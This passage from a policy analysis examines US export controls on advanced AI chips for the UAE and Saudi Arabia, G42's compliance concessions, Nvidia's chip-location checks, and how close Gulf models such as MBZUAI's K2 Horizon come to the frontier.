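Data centres will also keep costing money after they open. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost of an AI data centre, and owners replace them every three to six years, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected. At those rates, keeping one gigawatt of Stargate UAE up to date would cost between $4 billion and $10 billion a year. Rent from OpenAI could cover that while demand is strong. But a Gulf government would have to pay for any compute it keeps for its own use, including in years when oil is cheap or tankers can't leave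 the Gulf.

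## Who decides how the chips are used

Even Gulf companies with buildings, power and plenty of money need American permission to install advanced chips. Humain has a licence for a fixed amount of computing power. G42 is on a list of recipients that can buy without applying, but only until April 2027. In both cases, American officials also set conditions on what happens to the chips after delivery.

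### What the UAE export rule allows

The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups, and a country's group largely determines which American goods it can receive without a licence. Until July 10, 2026, the UAE was in two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. The UAE export rule moved it to group A:5, alongside India, South Korea and European states, as TNW notes. Officials justified the move by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

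Buyers in A:5 countries generally needed no licence for advanced AI chips at the time, but the department made an exception for the UAE and kept enforcing the licence requirement there. It exempted three classes of recipient, listed in the first three rows below. The Federal Register text also covers a wider set of sensitive goods, such as military items and thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

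| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods without a licence? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but the department intends to review its applications favourably | No | Does not apply |
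| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | No | No | Does not apply |

The last row excludes a lot of the Emirati economy, because the state owns so much of it. The oil company ADNOC and the Mubadala fund cannot use the exemption. Khazna is not on the list either, although G42 part-owns it. An excluded company also cannot get round the rule by having a ministry order chips for it. The law firm Skadden's guide to the rule, Egan, Leiter and colleagues' *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, warns exporters that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, not just the purchaser.

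An excluded company can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Companies that get in have to make fewer filings with the US committee that screens foreign investment, according to Egan and colleagues. That would help a company like MGX, which invests heavily in the United States.

The promise to MGX is weaker than a place on the list, because MGX still has to apply for each licence and an intention to review applications favourably doesn't oblige anyone to approve them. The promise could still give Abu Dhabi a second buyer if G42's approval lapses.

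The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can buy. Even so, the bureau expects it to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year. A few very large orders account for most of the Gulf's chips, so skipping 50 applications could be worth billions of dollars. Other American restrictions still apply to approved recipients, including those on dangerous uses and blacklisted companies.

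### What direct government access is worth

Government agencies have the best terms of any Emirati recipient. If the UAE's armed forces wanted 50,000 chips to train a model for intelligence work, they would not have to explain the project in a licence application or wait for American approval. Their access has no expiry date and doesn't depend on who owns G42. These terms give the UAE government more autonomy, and Saudi ministries have no comparable terms.

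The gain is narrow, however, because the chips have to stay with the government. A ministry could not pass them to ADNOC or use them to build a commercial cloud for customers in Africa. It would also need someone to run the machines, and the exemption does not cover government contractors. G42 is the obvious operator, but its own approval expires.

It is also unclear which institutions qualify for the exemption for "government agencies of the UAE". Most Emirati work on AI models takes place at institutions that the emirate of Abu Dhabi supports, such as the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI. If these count as government agencies, they can buy chips for as long as the rule lasts. Otherwise, they will need their own licence or computing time on someone else's machines.

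The US gave permission for all of this in advance, and the bureau could withdraw it overnight. Direct access lets the Emirati state act without asking each time, which matters a good deal in ordinary years, but it offers little protection in a serious quarrel with Washington, when the UAE would need it most.

### What G42 gave up, and what it got

G42 has been bargaining for American technology since at least 2024, and its concessions have grown.

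| Date | What G42 accepted | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A break with Huawei, a Microsoft board seat and audits by Microsoft | $1.5 billion and access to Microsoft's technology |
| May 2025 | A framework that reserved most of the chips for American companies | The prospect of up to 100,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips |
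| February and March 2026 | A monitoring system with a view for American officials | Continued access, subject to compliance |
| July 2026 | An expiry date tied to becoming an American company | Unlimited purchases until April 6, 2027 |

Microsoft's investment in G42 set the pattern. An assurance agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. Microsoft described the agreement as binding and the first of its kind, and according to TNW it gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology. G42 also moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had these audit rights before either government had settled how many chips the UAE could have.

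The May 2025 framework, which the U.S. Department of Commerce called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, greatly raised the possible number of chips, to a reported 100,000 a year for G42 alone. G42 waited another six months for permission to buy any under the framework.

The November 2025 approval covered only about a third of that annual number. It limited G42 and Humain each to computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, so a buyer can choose a different mix of chips but cannot get more compute by doing so. The approval also came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

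To meet the requirements, G42 built the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system for securing and monitoring American chips in its data centres. The system was running by March 26, 2026, according to the State Department statement that Bloomberg reported. In February Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a second layer, the "common operating picture", so that American policymakers could confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and suggested that other Pax Silica members might adopt it. But in March the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea.

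How useful the system is to Washington, and how risky it is for Abu Dhabi, depends on how much detail it records. A record of which companies rent which machines would reveal little about their work, but a record of what they run could expose the plans of an Emirati ministry or a foreign customer. It is unclear from public descriptions which of these the system will collect. Even the rental record would let American officials check on Emirati-owned computers in a way that no foreign government can check on Microsoft's.

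TNW argues that each of these concessions got G42 "a permission rather than a settlement". It is right that the permissions are not permanent, but it understates how much they improved. In October 2025 G42 could not buy the newest chips, and nine months later it could buy as many as Nvidia would sell it. An Emirati official could reasonably think that audits and monitoring were worth accepting in return.

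Some of the improvement may depend on who is in the White House. TNW, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began. At the February hearing, Democrats asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon that had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that this had won the UAE technology it would not otherwise have received, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But a later administration might have no such ties to Abu Dhabi, and it could review the approvals.

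### Becoming an American company

Audits and monitoring limit what G42 can do with its chips. The expiry date raises a different demand, for a change of ownership, which would affect who makes the company's decisions.

The deadline is April 6, 2027, according to the Federal Register, 270 days after the rule took effect. (Egan and colleagues give April 10, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on July 14.) If G42 and Core42 reapply instead of becoming "U.S. companies", they should apply by about March 2, since officials have 30 days to decide and another five to give their answer. The bureau could also extend the approval with a simple notice.

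G42 seems to have started looking at the ownership route almost immediately. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By the September talks, the options included bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the United States. No deal had become public by early December.

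Those options differ greatly in how much Abu Dhabi would have to give up, and the rule doesn't define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. On that reading, G42 might qualify by moving its head office there while keeping its Emirati owners. It would become directly subject to American law, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control it.

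The department may not accept a change in legal form alone. It already treats the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as Chinese. If it applied the same reasoning to G42, an American company with an Abu Dhabi parent would still count as Emirati. G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but their minority stakes evidently haven't been enough.

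Selling a majority stake to American owners would probably satisfy Washington and would make the company's chip supply more secure, but Abu Dhabi would lose control of the company. The American owners would normally choose most of the board, and through it they would decide which customers got compute when there wasn't enough for everyone. Emirati shareholders would still collect part of the profits and might keep a veto over some decisions.

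I would make a weaker claim for American ownership than TNW, which suggests that it "converts a licence into a property right". Even Amazon and Microsoft can send chips to the UAE freely only because they are on a list that the bureau can change, and American companies needed clearance for their Emirati data centres before the rule existed. An American-owned G42 could expect better treatment, and probably no expiry date, but it would still operate in a country where chips require a licence by default.

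Abu Dhabi might let a large, mostly American-owned business rent compute to foreign customers, and run the state's own sensitive work on a small number of chips that government agencies buy for themselves. This would suit a government that cares mainly about keeping its secrets, but it would do much less for one that wants to offer the world an alternative to American clouds.

### Saudi Arabia's separate position

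The UAE export rule doesn't apply to Saudi Arabia, which remains in the missile-technology group that the UAE left. The bureau still enforces the licence requirement for advanced chips going to countries in that group, so Humain, Saudi ministries and American companies that want to fill data centres in the kingdom all need licences. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, can send Nvidia chips to Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence, but the chips for its planned data centre with Humain need American approval.

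Humain's November 2025 approval would cover the 27,000 chips in its latest expansion with Nvidia, if Humain hasn't used much of the allowance elsewhere. Humain would need about 16 more approvals of the same size to get all 600,000 chips it has said it wants.

Each of those applications would give American officials a chance to make demands about Saudi Arabia's Chinese suppliers, its security arrangements or an unrelated dispute. In the UAE, by comparison, most of the pressure is concentrated on one date and one company.

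Washington has not publicly asked Saudi Arabia's Humain to become American. The US approval for Humain to buy chips came with security and reporting requirements but did not require a change in ownership. Riyadh therefore has less freedom to buy chips than Abu Dhabi but, for now, less reason to worry about losing its national AI company. That might change if Humain asked for the kind of unlimited access that G42 has.

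### What Congress may add

So far the executive branch has made nearly all these decisions, but Congress is now close to writing some of the rules into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, approved adding the three bills.

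The three proposals are not yet law, but their chances look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what each would do. All three are mainly about China, and each would affect the Gulf differently.

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. G42 already accepts monitoring, so the bill would change little for it at first. But G42 negotiated its current system and could try to negotiate an end to it, which it could not do with a statute.

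The main provision of the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which would leave Gulf operators with fewer potential customers. A third provision would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. If that provision covers friendly countries, it would affect Saudi Arabia much more than the UAE, because approved Emirati recipients don't need licences.

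The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would not directly affect Gulf buyers, but if it slowed Chinese chip production, it would delay when a Gulf government could credibly threaten to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia.

The executive branch would still mostly control export licences, which limits how much Congress can do directly. But the bills would make it harder for a president friendly to the Gulf governments to relax the monitoring of their chips. Those governments have concentrated on winning over the White House, and that strategy works less well if the rules are in a statute.

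### Nvidia's change of leadership

Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, as Al-Monitor reported in *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). On November 23, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

The episode probably won't reduce the Gulf's supply of chips by much. While Huang was out, Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. He thought they would survive without Huang but lose some momentum. Huang's return removes most of that concern. A more lasting consequence is that Nvidia has become stricter about where its chips go. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board has formed a committee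 on national security and export controls, and that President Trump, who welcomed Huang back, said the company should continue investigating its own compliance.

On November 30 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies each chip's identity and location. The requirement seems likely to cover Core42 and Humain. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A private supplier would therefore collect evidence for the US government as a condition of doing business, whether or not the Chip Security Act passes.

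Fleet Intelligence is better suited to catching smugglers than to addressing the main American worry about the Gulf. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that it can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shanghai, but it doesn't show who is using the chip. Critics of the UAE export rule fear that G42's capacity could end up being leased to China, as Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. A Chinese customer could rent that capacity without moving any chips.

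Nvidia's other new commitment addresses that worry more directly. The company will apply the Commerce Department's November limits on remote access worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Those rules single out five countries, none of them in the Gulf, but Nvidia will probably still ask Gulf operators more questions about their customers before it fills their next orders.

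### What a cut-off would do

If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, the company would only return to the ordinary licensing system. In a much harsher scenario, relations would then deteriorate badly, and Washington would refuse G42 any new licences and order American companies to stop serving it. This extreme case shows which parts of an AI business need continuing American permission.

The example below assumes that G42 owns 35,000 chips and that 5% of those still working fail each year. The 5% is only an illustration, since the real rate depends heavily on how intensively the chips are used and how well G42 cools them.

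| | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | About 34,850 work | About 33,250 work | About 30,000 work |
| Repairs | Spare parts cover most failures | Spares run short, and engineers strip broken machines for parts | Whole racks may go out of use |
| Software | Installed versions keep running | Security fixes and technical support are missing | The newest models may not run well |
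| American cloud services | Gone, perhaps within days | G42 has moved the work elsewhere or abandoned it | G42 relies on its own or Chinese clouds |
| Next generation of chips | Little lost | About one generation behind | About three generations behind |

In the first month, the most affected work would be what G42 runs on other companies' computers. G42 moved work onto Azure as part of the Microsoft deal, and Microsoft could end that service remotely. The chips in G42's own buildings would keep working. The UAE export rule doesn't require a company to return or switch off chips it received while it had approval. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to locate chips, check their health and verify their integrity, and none of those functions turns a chip off.

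Over the first year, repairs and software would become the main problems. American controls cover advanced chips and the software and technical knowledge that go with them. They also cover transfers inside the UAE, so G42 could not legally buy used chips from Amazon's data centres there. Much AI software is open source and could still be downloaded, but Nvidia's engineers would no longer be available, and a cluster of tens of thousands of chips is hard to keep running without the manufacturer's help.

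Even if nearly all of G42's chips still worked in the third year, they would equal a much smaller share of the world's annual sales of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI compute sold doubles every nine months, a rate at which annual sales would grow 16-fold over three years. If G42's chips equalled 1% of annual sales when the cut-off began, they would equal just under 0.4% after one year and about 0.05% after three. Almost all of that fall would come from other countries buying more, rather than from chips failing.

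If Washington refused to supply G42, it would probably also delay Stargate UAE, whose main user is to be OpenAI, an American company. But the UAE export rule lists OpenAI and Oracle in their own right, so they could buy the next chips themselves, leaving G42 as landlord. The Abu Dhabi campus could then keep growing while the Emirati share of its computing power shrank, which would limit the harm to the United States from cutting off G42.

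The UAE's government agencies would keep their own access unless Washington revoked that too. They could buy new chips for official work but could not legally transfer any to G42. G42 could keep answering requests from ministries and companies for years, because better software would get more out of its old chips. By the third year, though, it would have little chance of training a frontier model on them. The quality of its services would then depend on which models it could still obtain and whether anyone in the Gulf could build a good one.

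## Whether the Gulf can build leading models itself

MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, trained the strongest model from a Gulf institution so far, K2 Horizon, from scratch and released it on September 3, 2026. On a common index, K2 Horizon scored a few points below the leading Chinese open-weight models and far below the best American ones. A year earlier, MBZUAI's best-known model was an adaptation of a Chinese one, so the university has improved quickly. More chips would help it improve, but skilled people and good methods look scarcer than chips.

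### The four model families

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built Falcon, the Gulf's first well-known model. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a version with 180 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

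MBZUAI, Cerebras, and G42's subsidiary Inception built Jais, an Arabic and English model. They trained the first version in 2023 on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. Jais 2, a 70-billion-parameter model they also trained from scratch, followed in December 2025.

SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, built most of its first ALLaM models by adding Arabic words to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 models and training them further on Arabic and English text. It also trained a small ALLaM model from scratch. Humain now runs its chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model.

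The K2 models, which are unrelated to China's Kimi K2, come from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The institute started in May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026).

These families differ greatly in size, so the table compares their models by the computation used to train them, estimated from published sizes and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the estimate counts only that fraction.

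| Model | Release | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Starting point | Computation (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | From scratch | 0.03 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | From scratch | 3.8 |
| ALLaM 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 2's, plus more Arabic and English | Meta's Llama 2 | Mostly Meta's |
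| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | From scratch | 3.7 |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen2.5's, plus worked solutions | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Mostly Alibaba's |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | From scratch | 6.3 |
| K2 Horizon, largest version | September 2026 | 375 billion (23 billion used per token) | 17 trillion | From scratch | 2.4 |

The Gulf's training runs have hardly grown in three years. K2-V2 took less than twice as much computation as Falcon 180B, and the largest K2 Horizon model took less than either. Even all six K2 Horizon models together come to only about 9 trillion trillion operations. (These estimates leave out the final stages of training and the work of generating artificial training text, both of which have become more important.)

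Some of this training probably took place abroad. According to the technical report *K2-V2* (2025), MBZUAI divided each batch of 1,200 text sequences among groups of eight chips, with three sequences per group. That makes 400 groups, or 3,200 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Yet in the month MBZUAI released K2-V2, the head of Mubadala said the whole UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips. He may have been speaking loosely, but if he wasn't, the UAE's most important model at the time was trained at least partly on chips in another country, and another government could have interrupted the work.

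### Adapting a foreign model

Most of the computation in making a language model goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. A team that downloads an open-weight model skips this stage. The model already has general knowledge and a command of language, so the team spends much less money to teach it particular skills.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, describe how MBZUAI did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B:

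1. They fine-tuned it on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science. Scores on mathematics tests rose quickly during the first half-pass through the data and then levelled off.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding correct ones.
3. They added help at the moment of use. An outside model drew up a plan for each question, K2 Think wrote three answers, and an outside model compared them and kept the best.

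The second step, reinforcement learning, improved the already fine-tuned model by only about 5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The same training improved Alibaba's original model by nearly 40%, but that model still finished well behind the fine-tuned one. Most of the improvement evidently came from the worked solutions, which, like Alibaba's model, had been published by other developers.

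Cheng and colleagues reported that this system matched or beat much larger models at mathematics. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, disputed the result in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). They found that about half of the test problems from the Omni-MATH collection were also in the training data. The Omni-MATH problems carried about two-thirds of the weight in the headline score, so the overlap could have raised it considerably. The researchers also objected that MBZUAI had compared its system, which used several models and three attempts, with single models that answered once.

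The second objection is partly about labelling. Cheng and colleagues call K2 Think a "reasoning system" and describe the outside models openly, so a careful reader could tell what they had tested. The overlap is more serious, because a model that has seen a test problem in training may recall the answer instead of working it out.

MBZUAI changed its methods for the next version, removing from the training data problems that appeared in its main tests and having an outside company, Artificial Analysis, evaluate the model (*K2 Think V2*, 2026). Artificial Analysis found a gain of only 4 points over the model that K2 Think V2 started from, and a fall in the rate of invented answers on a test of factual knowledge from 89% to 52%. These results are believable for a useful model some way behind the leaders.

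### Training one from scratch

MBZUAI also replaced the Chinese base model in K2 Think V2 with its own K2-V2, and called the result "100% sovereign". In practice, this means MBZUAI can still produce the next version if Alibaba stops releasing models, and it can choose which languages and subjects the model learns first.

A team also learns things from pre-training that it wouldn't learn from adapting an existing model. During the K2-V2 run, the model's error rate sometimes jumped. The team wrote software to tell brief jumps, which usually correct themselves, from longer ones that can damage the model. After a long jump, the software restarted the run from an earlier saved copy. Most jumps came in the first 40% of training. Near the end, the model seemed to stop learning because the team had made the adjustments to it too small, so the team set a minimum size. A laboratory that had only adapted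 other people's models would first have faced these problems on a larger and more expensive run.

The claim of sovereignty needs qualifying, though, because K2-V2 learned some of its reasoning by imitating models from the United States and China. The *K2-V2* paper lists the models that wrote much of the model's artificial training text. Two Chinese Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote reasoning examples, a French Mistral model wrote questions and answers, and China's DeepSeek-R1 wrote further solutions. MBZUAI now holds all this text, so nobody can take it away. Imitation is an inexpensive way to catch up, but it is much less useful for getting ahead, because the leaders have no stronger model to copy.

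K2-V2 comes close to meeting MBZUAI's own definition of sovereignty, which requires no "hidden dependencies", because the team disclosed its dependence on foreign models. It would probably not meet a stricter definition that required the team to be able to do equally well without those models.

### What is new in K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon is a family of six models, ranging from a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones to a 375-billion-parameter flagship. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how MBZUAI made the flagship. Pre-training covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. A middle stage of 1.9 trillion tokens trained the model to handle much longer documents and introduced examples of AI agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and following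 instructions. It merged the copies into one model by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes, and finished with another round of fine-tuning. All the work after the middle stage took 13.3 days of running time.

Much of the design comes from published Chinese research. The flagship's mixture of experts follows DeepSeek's, and three of the smaller models copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3. But the team's original work includes a technique that applies the mixture-of-experts idea to attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. A 36-billion-parameter model with this technique nearly matches an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, while using one-seventh as many parameters per token. The flagship doesn't use the technique, but if it also works at that size, the next flagship could be cheaper to run.

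MBZUAI has published almost everything, including 380 intermediate versions of the models and 21.6 terabytes of training data. KIberblick found the promised data missing the day after launch, but the November technical report lists it as available. This openness lets outsiders check the university's claims and gives other countries a good reason to trust the models. It also means the UAE has no exclusive control over its best model, since a rival in Riyadh or Beijing can use the same data and code, and Abu Dhabi can't threaten to withdraw them.

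### How far behind the leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that evaluated K2 Think V2, combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into its Intelligence Index. It changes the tests several times a year, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The scores below all date from August and early September 2026 and apparently use version 4.1.1.

| Model | Country | Score |
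|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 52 |
| K2 Horizon, largest version | UAE | 47 |
| K2-V2 | UAE | 14 |

The strongest evidence that the Gulf can catch up is that the gap between the best Emirati model and the best American one shrank from about 50 points to 19 within a few months. K2-V2's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2*, and K2 Horizon's from a post by the company that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

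K2 Horizon scores 5 points lower than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model that needs a similar amount of computation to answer a question. K2 Horizon uses 23 billion parameters on each token, and Qwen 3.8 uses about 27 billion. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows new models, called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" in August because it nearly matched Chinese models many times its size.

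The flagship looks stronger in MBZUAI's own tests. It ranked first or second on most coding and agent tasks in a comparison with four other open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The comparison did not include Qwen 3.8. On a test of using software tools, the flagship scored 65.3 and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. *K2-Horizon* also reports that the model is weak in expert-level science, based on its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and CritPt, a set of physics research problems.

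That weakness probably matters more on later versions of the index. When Artificial Analysis made the tests harder in the autumn, K2 Horizon's score dropped to 31, according to the company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. On version 4.3, the American model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 34, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, also from Artificial Analysis. If K2 Horizon's 31 comes from the same version, it was 22 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 but only 3 behind GLM-5.2.

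Version 5 followed on October 27. It gives science a quarter of the weight, and 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers, which a model can't have seen in training. Artificial Analysis reported at the launch that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 on the new tests. Public tests had apparently made open-weight models look better than they were, and may do the same for K2 Horizon.

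The leading models are also still improving. The top score on version 5 was 58 at its launch, and by the end of November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. K2 Horizon's scores of 47 and 31 can't be compared with that 65 because the tests are different. But the top score rose 7 points in about a month, and MBZUAI has to improve that quickly just to keep the gap from growing.

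K2 Horizon therefore doesn't pass the third test, which requires home-made models near the frontier. It is good enough to be a fallback if the UAE lost access to American models. Ministries could run it on their own chips for drafting, coding and handling documents, but they would notice that it is weaker than the American models on hard technical work.

### Arabic

The Intelligence Index tests models mainly in English, so it measures little of their ability in Arabic. Artificial Analysis measures Arabic separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions. These can test whether a model understands standard written Arabic, but not whether it drafts a good Saudi contract or follows a caller who speaks a Moroccan dialect.

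Arabic is harder for most models because their training data contains so little of it. Models designed around English also split Arabic words into more pieces, called tokens, which makes every Arabic answer slower and more expensive. ALLaM's enlarged vocabulary was meant to fix this, and MBZUAI designed K2-V2's tokens for both English and Arabic.

Gulf developers have an advantage in Arabic-language models. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute reported that an Arabic version of Falcon-H1 with 34 billion parameters scored about 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of a Meta model twice its size. But Meta's model was a year old by then, and the leading American and Chinese models of late 2026 would be much harder to beat.

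The advantage may not last, because very large general models incidentally learn a lot of Arabic. Arabic made up only 2.1% of K2-V2's 12 trillion pre-training tokens, but that is about 260 billion tokens, while the first Jais, a specialist Arabic model, was trained on about 116 billion. A developer in California or Hangzhou that trained on a larger dataset with a similar share of Arabic would have even more, though it might lack the Gulf's legal records, broadcasts and government documents. Some customers in the region already choose foreign models, like the company in Dubai that chose Alibaba's Qwen for its Arabic-speaking avatars.

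Gulf governments have a political reason to keep making Arabic models even if foreign ones become better. Zalayat argues that local models will let them filter criticism and promote their own version of events. A government that wants this control has to own the model or be able to alter someone else's, but the model doesn't need to be near the frontier.

### What 35,000 chips could train

A simple calculation shows what a developer could train with sole use of the 35,000 GB300-class chips approved for G42 or Humain.

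Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 360 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the calculations and is rarely used in training. Without it, each chip can perform up to 2.5 quadrillion operations a second. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40% of the theoretical speed is a reasonable result for a well-run cluster.

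- 35,000 chips × 2.5 quadrillion × 40% = 35 quintillion (3.5 × 10^19) operations a second.
- 10^26 operations ÷ 3.5 × 10^19 a second = about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

The target is 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations, about 16 times as many as K2-V2 took. The result depends on how well the cluster runs and who else is using it.

| Cluster | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
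| 35,000 chips at 40% of theoretical speed | 33 |
| 35,000 chips at 25% | 53 |
| 35,000 chips at 40%, with faster 8-bit arithmetic | 17 |
| 11,000 chips at 40% | 105 |

The last row roughly matches the part of Humain's latest Nvidia expansion that its American customer won't use. Even that part could complete one large training run in three and a half months. On the full 35,000 chips, training K2-V2 would take about two days, and training all six K2 Horizon models would take about three.

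Such a run would also be large by the leading labs' standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The hardware for one run of this size is therefore within the Gulf's reach, and a shortage of approved chips is no longer a good explanation for why the Gulf has no frontier model.

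Kaplan also wrote, less encouragingly for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. If Anthropic can train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, that is because it knows how to use them well, and an export licence doesn't provide that knowledge. A Gulf laboratory that used the same amount of computation with K2 Horizon's methods would get a better model than K2 Horizon, but probably not one as good as Claude.

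The K2 models support Kaplan's point. The K2 Horizon flagship took about 40% as much training computation as K2-V2 and scored 33 points higher on the index. Some of that gain must come from the heavier final training and the artificial text, which the 40% estimate leaves out. But most of the ideas behind it were new to MBZUAI and cost little to adopt. Followers can improve very quickly while applying published methods, but they slow down when they reach the methods that the leaders keep secret.

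Finding new methods also takes chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test each idea and most ideas fail. MBZUAI's release of K2 Horizon contains logs from 58 training runs for six finished models, and a frontier laboratory has to do far more. A Gulf developer with 35,000 chips for a year could do one training run of 10^26 operations and have about ten times as much computation left for experiments. That would be a serious research programme, though tiny compared with what the leading American developers have.

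Reserving a cluster of 35,000 chips for a national laboratory would cost its owner around $2 billion a year in lost income. Such a cluster needs 70 to 110 megawatts and, at the revenue per megawatt that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, could earn perhaps $140 million to $210 million a month from paying customers. Abu Dhabi can afford to lose that income more easily than Humain can.

### Whether the Gulf has the people

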